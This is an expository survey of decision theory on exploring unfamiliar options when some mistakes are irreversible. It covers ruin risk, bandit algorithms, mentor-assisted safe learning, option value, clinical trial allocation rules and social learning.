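If ruin is impossible, a longer horizon makes trying worthwhile, as it did in the four-round example. Trying is slightly worse than not trying over a horizon of 10 periods, but better from 12 periods on. With a 4% chance of ruin, a longer horizon makes trying worse. The break-even probability of ruin rises with the horizon $T$ but never reaches 3%, because ruin destroys the same periods in which the chooser would have benefited from the better option, so the possible gain and the possible loss both grow in proportion to $T$.

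For long horizons, the break-even probability of ruin is roughly the chance of success times the proportional improvement, here 0.3 × 10% = 3%. If success doubled the payoff, it would be 30%. A small risk of ruin therefore rules out trying for modest improvements but not for very large ones. The break-even probability is lower if ruin also harms other people. If that harm is as large as the chooser's own loss, the break-even probability over 100 periods falls from 2.7% to 1.3%.

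Probabilities this small are hard to establish. The chooser can't learn $p$ from their own experience, because a single ruinous result prevents further trials. Even with other people's results, it takes about 110 trials in a row without ruin to be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.027.

Small risks also add up. Someone who tries 50 unfamiliar options once each, with a 2% chance of ruin each time, has a 64% chance of ruin overall. UCB1, the standard optimistic rule, would run this risk because it begins by trying every option once.

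### The assumption that every mistake is recoverable

Most of the theory of exploration excludes ruin by assumption, as Liaw and Plaut (2026) describe in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Bandit models usually keep payoffs, or at least expected payoffs, within fixed limits. In models where each action can affect the situation the agent faces next, theorists typically assume that the agent periodically starts afresh or can get from any situation to any other. Starting afresh is realistic for a chess program in training, which begins a new game after every loss, but not for a driver who has a fatal crash.

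Some guarantees avoid these assumptions by being weaker. They compare the agent only with the best that anyone could still do from its current position, so an agent stuck in a terrible situation meets them because no action there would help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses its "Heaven or Hell" problem to show what goes wrong without any such assumption. An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

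No method can guarantee a good result here. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round, Hell gives 0, and the agent takes the left-hand action with probability $a$. Over $T$ rounds, its expected regret is about $(1-a)T$ if Heaven is on the left and $aT$ if Heaven is on the right. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to the horizon. Learning can't help, because the agent observes nothing until it has made the only choice that affects its reward.

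This rules out guarantees, but an agent with a prior can still choose sensibly. If it thinks both arrangements are equally likely, it expects a reward of 0.5 per round from either action. It should refuse both if a familiar third option gives 0.6 per round, and try one if the familiar option gives 0.4.

### Agents that try everything

Exploring thoroughly enough to do well in every possible world can be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still achievable. This is the weaker kind of guarantee, which doesn't count past mistakes against the agent.

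Cohen and colleagues assume that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. They prove that, under this assumption, any event will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no means of destroying itself would have lost much of its power to act.

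The proof relies on a lemma that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions forever. Suppose it tries some sequence five times and then never again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the sixth try. The agent does badly in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of tries. If one of these sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving unlimited attempts is zero.

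The theorem gives no timescale, so the fatal attempt might come later than anyone cares about. It also applies only to agents that refuse to rule out any computable environment, and few people meet that standard. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he didn't test the idea and so never settled the question.

An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. A second action gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the second action always giving 0 and 25% to it giving 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 per round, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the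 agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will always give 0. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455 per round, so the agent sticks to the safe action.

UCB1, by contrast, never gives up on an option. When some options are deadly, that persistence is a reason to avoid the rule.

### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut ask what an agent can learn if it can always choose to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy is known to work in the most familiar situation, and the distance from that situation measures how unfamiliar a new one is. Similar situations have similar rewards, since moving one unit away changes the reward for committing by at most $L$.

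The first of their two impossibility theorems concerns an agent that commits in the first round regardless of what it sees. Suppose the reward for committing at distance $d$ is $1 - Ld$. The expected loss from the first commitment is then at least $L$ times the average distance, minus 1. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, for example if the chance of a distance greater than $r$ is $1/r$, the average distance is infinite and so is the expected regret. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing doesn't help, and neither does committing only with some fixed probability.

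The result depends on the average distance being infinite. If it is finite, the expected loss from one careless commitment is also finite, though it may still be far larger than anything the agent could gain later.

The other theorem shows that caution also has limits. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, $L$ is 1, and every situation lies at a distance of 1,000. Committing might yield 1 everywhere, or it might yield $1-d$, which is −999 at this distance. Both possibilities fit what the agent knows about the familiar situation. The agent may lose 999 in one round if it ever commits, or miss out on 1,000 in total if it never does, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

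This example doesn't fully support Liaw and Plaut's conclusion that the agent should then always abstain. An agent that thinks both possibilities are equally likely has an expected loss of 499.5 if it commits once and then chooses the better option based on the result, and 500 if it always abstains. Abstaining is clearly better only if payoffs can fall more steeply with distance. With $L=2$, for example, the expected loss from committing once is about 1,000.

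Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm limits the possible loss from any experiment. It defines a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells, treats the situations within a cell as nearly alike, and commits in a cell until the results show committing there is harmful.

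With 1,000 rounds and $L=1$, the radius is 6.9, so a single commitment can lose at most about 7 on average, while the whole run could earn up to 1,000. Inside the region, the algorithm is optimistic and commits wherever the payoff could plausibly be positive. The caution comes from the region's boundary, which the agent sets by distance before it has any results.

For a fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, but this can be very slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the average regret takes about 8 times as many rounds if one number describes each situation, and about 4,000 times as many if ten numbers are needed. Frequent unfamiliar situations also slow progress. In the example where the chance of a distance above $r$ is $1/r$, the agent abstains in 14% of rounds when there are 1,000, and still in 7% when there are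 a million.

The algorithm requires $L$ and the noise level of the payoffs as inputs. It also assumes that situations arrive as independent draws from an unchanging distribution, and that payoffs have no sudden drops. A more important limit is that no loss in this model is final. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given loss becomes acceptable if the horizon is long enough, which is why the trusted region can grow with the number of rounds. In the ruin example the loss grows with the horizon, so that reasoning fails. Liaw and Plaut suggest studying traps with no escape as an alternative.

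### Asking a mentor

Someone who knows which action leads to Heaven can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by telling the agent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes these payoffs, but it tries to maximise their product. A 99.9% chance of safety per round leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, so a low average risk isn't enough, and the agent's total risk over all rounds has to approach the mentor's.

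The agent must also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of rounds in which it asks for help must fall towards zero. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar situations, so that using the mentor's answer from one situation in another adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

They prove that these assumptions aren't enough. For any agent that asks the mentor ever more rarely, there are problems in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, and the safe action in each section is unrelated to the safe action in the others.

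For example, suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 equal sections and $L=1$, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has no advice for at least 9,000 sections, and half of its guesses there are wrong. Each mistake carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and the agent knows which family of policies to search. It predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning method that uses occasional random questions to the mentor. It also asks the mentor whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the predicted action.

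The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the agent makes at most 100 mistakes and none adds more than 0.0001 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 1%. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In their follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments where some actions have permanent effects. They start the agent and the mentor from the same point and compare their total rewards, so the comparison counts the full loss if the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven.

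This result differs from the ruin example because the risk of a permanent mistake falls as the horizon $T$ grows. Such a mistake can lose at most about $T$. If one number describes each situation, the total chance of a permanent mistake falls roughly like $T^{-1/4}$, so the expected loss grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the loss per round goes to zero. With a fixed $p$, as in the ruin example, the loss per round would not go to zero.

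The agent has to ask a great many questions. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 32,000 questions over a million rounds if one number describes each situation, but more than 500,000 if it takes ten. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar situations are, which amounts to always recognising when something is unfamiliar. The follow-up describes that as a major unsolved problem.

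Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. No real machine could carry out Mentee's idealised Bayesian calculation over all computable environments, but the paper's argument for having the mentor choose actions is still useful in practice. A mentor who chooses the actions may never stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence, even if they couldn't identify it as dangerous. Letting the agent explore while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions works only if the mentor recognises every danger.

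In all of these models, the agent is only as safe as its mentor. If no nearly safe mentor exists for some high-stakes use of AI, Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest it may be better to avoid that use.

### Staying close to a known baseline

A company with a working product may have no mentor, but it does know roughly what the product earns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a business that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. In general, if the default option pays $\mu_0$ on average and the allowed shortfall is $\alpha$, the expected payoffs of the chosen options must satisfy

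$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every } t.$$

Their rule, Conservative UCB, uses a budget much like OTO's. Each round with the default option adds $\alpha\mu_0$. Before trying the option that UCB recommends, the company calculates a lower bound on the budget that would remain. If the bound is negative, the company uses the default instead.

Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the allowed shortfall is 10%, so the company must average at least 0.45. An unknown option might earn nothing. If the company uses the default for nine rounds, it earns 4.5 and can try the new option in the tenth, because 4.5 over ten rounds still averages 0.45. As long as the new option's lower bound stays at 0, the company can use it in only one round in ten. If the lower bound rises above 0.45, the company can use the option in any round without risking too low an average.

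A simpler plan is to use the default until the reward accumulated above the required minimum covers the worst losses UCB could cause, and then explore freely. This multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB instead adds a term of order $K\ln n/(\alpha\mu_0)$ for $K$ new options and $n$ rounds. Wu and colleagues proved that no method can avoid added regret of this order, apart from the logarithmic factor, even if the limit applies only to the final total. In simulations with a 10% limit, Conservative UCB eventually performed almost as well as ordinary UCB.

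This approach protects against a costly period of experiments, but it doesn't protect against ruin. The budget works because a trial can't pay less than 0 on average and the company can always return to the default. If a trial could end all revenue, the company couldn't risk it until it had earned 90% of its planned total, and only a tenth of the horizon would then remain to use a discovery.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) recommends such methods for health care and investment, where people can't tolerate doing worse than the baseline. A limit on total losses may suit an investor, but in a hospital it would allow a fatal experiment on one patient if good results for earlier patients had built up a large enough budget.

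### Waiting for information

In the bandit problem, the value of information favours trying the unfamiliar option. But if trying is irreversible and waiting reveals what the chooser needs to know, the value of information can favour waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, for decisions about developing natural land. They called the benefit of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value".

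*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a two-period model. As a numerical example, suppose that developing a valley now brings a net benefit of 1 in the first period. In the second period, a developed valley is worth either 10 or −8, with equal probability, and everyone will know which by the start of that period. The development is irreversible.

| First-period decision | Expected total |
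|---|---|
| Develop now | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Wait, but ignore the coming information | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Wait, then develop only if it is worth 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

An analyst who uses average values throughout compares 2 for developing now with 1 for delaying, and recommends developing now. The correct value for delaying is 5. The difference of 4 between the two values for delaying is the quasi-option value, which comes from the 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 8.

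Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this quantity is a case of the value of information defined earlier. Investment theorists call it the value of the option to postpone a project, and it does not depend on risk aversion.

An irreversible step can still be right, as Arrow and Fisher stressed. If development brought 6 in the first period instead of 1, developing now would be worth 7 and waiting would still be worth 5. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now by a definite amount, and in this example developing now becomes the better choice once the first-period benefit exceeds 4.

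The OECD lists three conditions for waiting to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more. In the example, delay would be worth 1 and development 2 if no new information arrived. Fisher likewise says that postponing an investment decision gains nothing unless one learns something in the meantime.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that arrives independently of development and information that comes only from developing. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a valley's plants without anyone building there. But to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, a company probably has to drill. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development is stronger, as in a bandit problem. Even then, a few exploratory wells may reveal as much as a whole oil field would, with far less permanent damage.

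For someone considering a dangerous unfamiliar option, this suggests looking for evidence that doesn't require taking the option, or for a trial small enough to undo. If neither exists, waiting doesn't reduce the risk of trying it later.

### When the familiar option is dangerous too

In the ruin calculation, the familiar option was safe. Suppose instead that it carries a 1% chance of ruin in every period, as living with an untreated disease might. Its expected total over 100 periods falls from 100 to about 63. If the better option yields 1.1 per period and also removes the danger, success is worth 110, and the break-even value of $p$ rises from 0.027 to 0.22.

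A longer horizon now strengthens the case for trying. Over 1,000 periods, the familiar option is worth only about 99, because ruin usually comes long before the end. Trying the unfamiliar option is then worthwhile even if every failure is ruinous, so that trying carries a 70% chance of immediate ruin. But this depends on the better option removing the 1% risk of ruin. If it leaves that risk in place and yields 10% more, the break-even value over 100 periods is about 0.025, close to the original figure.

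Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, finds the same reversal in an agent that simply maximises its expected discounted reward. The agent has a stock of some resource, and its run ends in catastrophe if the stock falls to zero. It knows the probabilities, so it has nothing to learn, but it faces the same choice between a safe and a risky action as an explorer does.

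In one of Chen's examples, the safe action loses 16 units every time. The risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. Although the safe action is slightly better on average, an agent with 16 units or fewer should gamble, because the safe action would lead to catastrophe immediately and the gamble gives it a 40% chance of continuing. Chen tested 69 cases in which both actions lose on average, and in all of them the best policy was to gamble when closest to catastrophe. Catastrophe is certain under any policy in these cases, so the gamble only postpones it.

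Doing nothing may not be safe either. Liaw and Plaut's agent can always abstain without penalty, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may harm the patient as surely as one that makes a mistake. Even when abstaining is safe, it can sacrifice a substantial gain. In the original ruin example, with 1,000 periods and a 1% chance of ruin, refusing the unfamiliar option means giving up an expected gain of about 20 periods' payoff.

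Sometimes it is best to build up a larger stock before taking a risk. In another of Chen's examples, the safe action gains 1 unit each time, while the risky one gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. Although the risky action gains about 5 on average, an agent with a small stock should take the safe action until it could survive a loss of 30, and only then switch to the risky one.

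## Who has to benefit from the information?

A person may face a choice only once, but others in their community may face it thousands of times. A traveller with one evening in town can still discover something that helps everyone who reads their review. The length of the horizon therefore depends on whose later choices count and whether the information reaches the people who make them.

### Askell's case for less evidence

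Donors usually prefer charitable programmes with more evidence behind them, other things being equal. The philosopher Amanda Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, argues for the opposite preference in three steps:

1. Donors should choose by expected value, and that includes the value of what a grant teaches.
2. An estimate based on little evidence is less "resilient", meaning that new evidence is likely to move it further. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to an untested coin and to one that has been tossed a million times, but five heads in a row would change only the first estimate.
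3. The further new evidence can move an estimate, the more it can improve later decisions.

So if two programmes have the same "concrete value" (expected value apart from the value of information), donors should prefer the one with less evidence.

Suppose a grant to a familiar programme reliably saves 100 lives. The same grant to an unfamiliar programme is equally likely to save 160 or 40, so it also saves 100 on average. One donor gives now, and ten others each make one grant after seeing the result. Without new evidence, all ten would choose the familiar programme.

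| First grant | Lives saved by first grant | Lives saved by ten later grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar programme | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Unfamiliar programme | 100 | ½(1,600) + ½(1,000) = 1,300 | 1,400 |

The first donor's own grant does equally well on average either way. The extra 300 lives come entirely from the other donors' grants.

Askell's own example is about a drug that doctors already prescribe. It adds either two or ten years of life, with equal probability, while older drugs reliably add five on average. A $5,000 trial would settle which. If the answer is two, doctors switch and each later patient gains three years, so the trial adds an expected 1.5 years per patient. Each treatment costs $100, so the same money could buy 50 treatments, worth 300 years. The trial is therefore the better use of the money if more than 200 patients follow. (The talk says 2,000, but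 its own figures imply 200.)

### How much depends on "equal expected value"?

A tie between two programmes favours Askell's conclusion in two ways. Trying the unfamiliar one sacrifices no expected value, and even a slightly good result would change the next choice. One trial of option B from the opening section was worth about 0.15 per later choice, but it would have been worth 0.28 if B's posterior mean had equalled A's.

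Such ties are uncommon near the top of the ranking, because shrinkage lowers a high estimate more when it is noisier. To match A's posterior mean of 0.80, B would need a raw estimate of 2.6. An option measured as imprecisely as B has about a 7% chance of scoring that high, whereas an option measured as well as A has a 19% chance of reaching the same posterior mean. Askell (2019) accepts more generally, in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, that given a sceptical prior, an intervention may need substantial positive evidence before its expected value is much higher than that of doing nothing.

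But an exact tie isn't necessary if enough people will use the result. In the grant example, let $q$ be the probability that the unfamiliar programme saves 160 lives, and $n$ the number of later grants. Trying it changes the expected total by

$$(120q - 60) + 60nq,$$

which is positive when $q > 1/(2+n)$. With no later grants, $q$ must be above 50%. With ten, 8.3% is enough. At $q = 10\%$, the unfamiliar programme saves only 52 lives on average, about half as many as the familiar one, yet trying it still saves 12 more lives over the eleven grants.

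So a sceptical prior makes a trial harder to justify but doesn't refute the argument. More seriously, $n$ should include only the later grants that a good result would redirect. Someone has to measure what the programme achieved, publish the result, and persuade later donors to act on it. If each step has a 60% chance, all three happen only 22% of the time, and ten later grants count as about two. The required $q$ then rises to 24%, and the programme with a 10% chance is no longer worth trying.

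Which results need to be published depends on what people would otherwise do. In the grant example, later donors choose the familiar programme by default, so only good results from the unfamiliar one would change their choice. In Askell's drug example, doctors already prescribe the new drug, so only bad results would change what they prescribe. A journal that printed only successes would serve the donors well but not the doctors, unless the doctors knew about the trial and took the lack of a published result as a sign of failure.

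Askell similarly says that exploring is most worthwhile when an option's value is very uncertain, when people can use the answer repeatedly, and when getting it is cheap and quick. In the talk, she tentatively endorses only the modest conclusion that donors should explicitly include the value of information in their assessments, and this seems right.

### Patients in a trial and patients afterwards

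In medicine, exploring often benefits people other than those who take the risks. A patient in a trial may get the worse treatment so that doctors can treat later patients better.

Doctors traditionally justify this by "equipoise", meaning uncertainty or honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. Equipoise resembles Askell's tie. If the treatments seem equally good beforehand, a patient loses nothing on average by being assigned one at random. But once results start to favor one treatment, the next patient assigned to the other can expect a worse outcome.

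How far a trial should put reliable conclusions ahead of its own patients' treatment depends on the patient horizon, the number of people inside and outside the trial whom its conclusions will help. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts coronary artery disease with a rare childhood cancer. Nearly everyone who stands to benefit from a trial in coronary artery disease is outside it, so reliable conclusions matter most. With the rare cancer, a large share of all patients may be in the trial, so their own treatment matters much more.

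*N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* describes the extreme case in which every present and future patient joins a trial that splits them evenly between two treatments. Half would get the worse treatment, and nobody would be left to use the answer, so the patients would do no better on average than if their doctors had guessed.

Between these extremes, the best size for a trial grows with the square root of the population. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, prove this for a wide class of outcomes, extending earlier work on success-or-failure outcomes. The reason is roughly as follows. With $n$ patients, a trial is likely to pick the wrong treatment only if the true difference is smaller than about $1/\sqrt n$. The chance of such a small difference is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and so is the harm of each mistake, which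 makes the expected harm to each later patient proportional to $1/n$. The harm to patients in the trial is proportional to $n$. For a population of $N$, the total is about

$$an + \frac{bN}{n},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$, and it is lowest at $n = \sqrt{bN/a}$.

Suppose the standard treatment works half the time and the new one's success rate has a uniform prior. Stallard and colleagues' approximate formula then gives exactly $\sqrt N$ patients on the new treatment, where $N$ is the population size. That is 10 for a population of 100 (the exact optimum is 9), 100 for 10,000 and 1,000 for a million. A larger population justifies trying the new treatment on more people, but on a smaller share of the population. In a more realistic case, a vaccine for about 108,000 Navajo children born over 20 years, the best trial would enrol 4,747 children, or 4%.

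The usual way of choosing a trial's size ignores the size of the population. In one of their examples, Stallard and colleagues work out how large the population would have to be to justify two conventional trial sizes. A trial of 111 patients would be right for a population of about 3,000, and a trial of 704 would be right for slightly more than 100,000.

The horizon may also end unexpectedly because a better drug arrives. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) extends a standard patient-horizon model to this case. If the chance of a new drug is the same after every patient, the uncertain horizon amounts to geometric discounting, which the Gittins index uses.

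### Gittins allocation against equal allocation

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, measured the conflict between the interests of present and future patients. They simulated 10,000 trials, each with 148 patients, in which the old treatment worked 30% of the time and the new one 50%. A trial's power is the probability that it produces a statistically significant result in favour of the better treatment.

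| Allocation rule | Patients treated successfully | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40% | 81% |
| Thompson sampling (softened) | 44% | 80% |
| UCB | 45% | 80% |
| Gittins index | 47% | 36% |

Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced a 50% success rate, so the Gittins rule achieved most of the possible gain, with about 11 extra successes per trial. But it assigned an average of only 19 patients to the old treatment, too few for a convincing comparison.

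The loss of power matters if doctors adopt the new treatment only after a significant result. Each later patient then loses an expected $0.2 \times (0.81 - 0.36) = 0.09$ successes, so these losses cancel out the trial's 11 extra successes after about 124 patients. For a common disease, equal allocation is clearly better by this standard.

If doctors instead used whichever treatment looked better, the Gittins rule would compare well with equal allocation. It abandoned the better treatment in only 0.35% of the simulated trials, while a comparison of the two success rates after equal allocation would favour the worse treatment about 0.6% of the time. So the Gittins rule identified the better treatment reliably but seldom produced the kind of evidence required in medicine. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) questions that requirement, citing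 Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov's conclusion that trials designed to support nearly optimal treatment choices can be much smaller than trials designed for conventional power.

However, Villar and colleagues point out that a rule without random assignment lets an unscrupulous sponsor steer healthier patients to a favoured treatment, and gradual changes in which patients enrol can distort the comparison. The rule also needs each patient's result before the next patient arrives.

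When a trial tests several new treatments, a compromise works well. Villar and colleagues assigned a fixed share of patients to the old treatment and allocated the rest by Gittins index. In simulated trials of four treatments with 423 patients, this gave a success rate of 43% and power of 92%. Equal allocation gave 35% and 81%, and the pure Gittins rule gave 47% and 43%.

Later studies found the same conflict. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) reports the largest gains for patients and considerably lower power when outcomes are normally distributed. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, found that the Gittins index, Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling helped trial patients more than cautious methods did, but often with more bias, more false positives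 and less power.

An allocation rule that benefits patients on average can also give most of them the worse treatment in a particular trial. Robertson and colleagues simulated a randomised version of the Gittins rule with 654 patients and success rates of 25% and 35%. It produced an average of 222 successes, compared with 196 for equal allocation. But the range they report runs from 645 more patients on the better treatment to 619 more on the worse one.

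In the 1980s, doctors tested ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, on critically ill newborns, using a rule that shifted assignments towards the treatment that was succeeding. The first baby received ECMO and survived, the second received conventional care and died, and the next ten all received ECMO and survived. The allocation suited those babies, but because only one had received conventional care, the result was so controversial that researchers ran a second trial with fixed randomisation. Pawel and Held calculate that the first trial's data give a 99% probability that ECMO is better if equal effectiveness is ruled out beforehand, but only 86% if the treatments are initially given a 50% probability of being equally good.

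### Waiting for someone else to try

When nobody assigns the trials, each person may wait for others to run them. Suppose a farmer can test a new seed at a cost of 1.5. The seed has a 20% chance of proving better, which would be worth 10 to every farmer who sees the result. A farmer alone expects to gain 2, more than the test costs, and so runs it.

Now suppose two farmers can see each other's fields, and each must decide this season without knowing what the other will do. Testing still yields 0.5 on average, but waiting yields 2 if the neighbour tests. If both reason the same way, the only stable outcome is for each to test with a probability of 25%, because testing and waiting are then equally good. The chance that anyone tests falls from 100% to 44%. With ten farmers it falls to 27%, although the information is now worth 20 to the group instead of 2. If they can decide again next season,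 someone will probably test eventually, but the delay leaves all of them worse off.

Economists call this free-riding, and two papers by economists analyse it in bandit problems where everyone sees everyone's results. In "Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits" (2005), Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps study an uncertain option that is either good or worthless. A good one produces occasional successes, and a single success proves that it is good. As long as no success arrives, the players become more pessimistic. A cooperating group of $N$ players should give up when the probability that the option is good falls to

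$$\frac{s}{g + N(\lambda/r)(g-s)},$$

where $s$ is the safe option's payoff, $g$ the average payoff of a good uncertain option, $\lambda$ the rate at which a good option produces successes and $r$ the discount rate. With $s=1$, $g=2$ and $\lambda=r$, one player alone stops at 1/3 and a cooperating group of ten at 1/12. Ten self-interested players who all behave alike stop at 1/3, as if nobody else could use what they learned. Groups do better if their members take turns.

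In "Strategic Experimentation" (1999), Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris described a partial remedy they called the encouragement effect. If early results are good, other players will start experimenting, and the first player will learn from their trials. This gives each player an extra reason to go first, but free-riding still leaves the group with too little exploration.

Customers who each buy once have even less reason to explore. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies groups in which each person makes a few decisions and so has some use for the information. It proves that these groups can still fail to learn, with losses that grow in proportion to time, although failure isn't inevitable.

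Copying can stop exploration even when nobody is deliberately waiting for others to explore. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents that could see good options chosen by their peers settled on those options and stopped trying others. Populations of GPT-OSS agents that could see their peers' choices tried far fewer options than populations of agents working alone. Making the agents explore independently did not reliably make the social groups do better than the solo agents, so a lack of exploration wasn't their only problem.

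### Pessimism traps

A group may also stop exploring because its members have good reason to expect failure. The philosopher Jennifer Morton calls this a pessimism trap. People from a disadvantaged community see few others like them succeed at something ambitious, such as a demanding degree, so they choose safer goals. Their choices leave the next generation with equally discouraging evidence.

Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, models the trap as an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow those before them. Members of a community choose in turn between an ambitious option and a modest one. The ambitious option is better, but at the start each option seems equally likely to be the better one. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability $p > 1/2$, and sees what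 earlier people chose but not how it turned out.

Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and the first two people both receive misleading hints and choose the modest option. The third person can infer both hints from those choices, and two hints for the modest option outweigh one for the ambitious option. The third person therefore chooses the modest option whatever their own hint, so their choice reveals nothing about that hint. Everyone after them is in the same position. When $p$ is 0.6, the community ends up in the trap about 31% of the time, and making the community larger does not reduce that chance.

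This differs from free-riding in what people can observe. The farmers see one another's results and wait for them. In the trap, nobody sees results, and each person makes the best choice their evidence allows. If outcomes were visible, one person taking the ambitious option would end the trap, because in this model the better option always succeeds.

Ravichandran proposes an intermediate subsidy for the ambitious option, which persuades only people whose own hint favours that option, so choices become informative again. A smaller subsidy changes nobody's choice, while a larger one leads everyone to take the ambitious option, and later people attribute those choices to the money. In the example, the subsidy has to be between about 20% and 54% of the reward for choosing correctly. Once enough people have revealed their hints, the community moves to the better option and stays there after the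 payments end. The expected number of subsidised rounds is below $4/(2p-1)$, or 20 when $p$ is 0.6.

When there are several communities, the government may not know which option is better for each. Ravichandran proves that subsidies of randomly chosen sizes still lead every community to its better option with high probability, given enough time. A subsidy of the wrong size does no harm, and one of the right size only encourages people to act on their own evidence.

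Simulations with up to 1,000 people support the analysis for a single community, but nobody has tested the subsidy on real communities. The model also omits much of what makes ambition difficult. Pursuing a degree takes years of investment and may fail even when it was the right choice, whereas the reward in the model is immediate and risk-free.

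## Do people explore unfamiliar options as the theory says they should?

The theory predicts that the same person, with the same beliefs and tastes, may avoid an unfamiliar option when choosing once but try it when many choices remain. Psychologists have tested this by varying the number of remaining choices while keeping everything else fixed.

### The horizon task

The most direct test is the horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014. In each game, a player chooses between two slot machines whose payoffs vary around fixed averages with a standard deviation of 8 points. One machine's average is 40 or 60 points, and the other's differs from it by 4 to 30 points. The experimenters dictate the first four choices. In some games, the player tries one machine once and the other three times, which leaves the first less familiar. In others, the player tries each machine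 twice. The player then makes either one free choice or six, and knows in advance which it will be.

In ordinary bandit experiments, people return to options that pay well, so they end up knowing most about the options they like best. A researcher then can't easily tell whether someone chose an option for its high payoff or for its familiarity. The forced trials avoid this problem by making the amount of information about each option independent of its payoffs, but only up to the first free choice, so researchers usually analyse that choice alone.

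In a study by Wilson and colleagues, 30 students each played 320 games. With six free choices left, the students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. They were in effect giving it a bonus, and for 25 of the 30 students that bonus was larger with six choices left than with one. The students also chose more randomly when they had six choices left, which is a cruder way of exploring.

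The students' bonus was larger than optimal. For a player with no useful prior, a second trial of a machine would typically move its estimated average by 5.7 points. With five choices left after that trial, the information is worth sacrificing about 4 points, or slightly more if the player also counts what further trials would reveal, but not 8.

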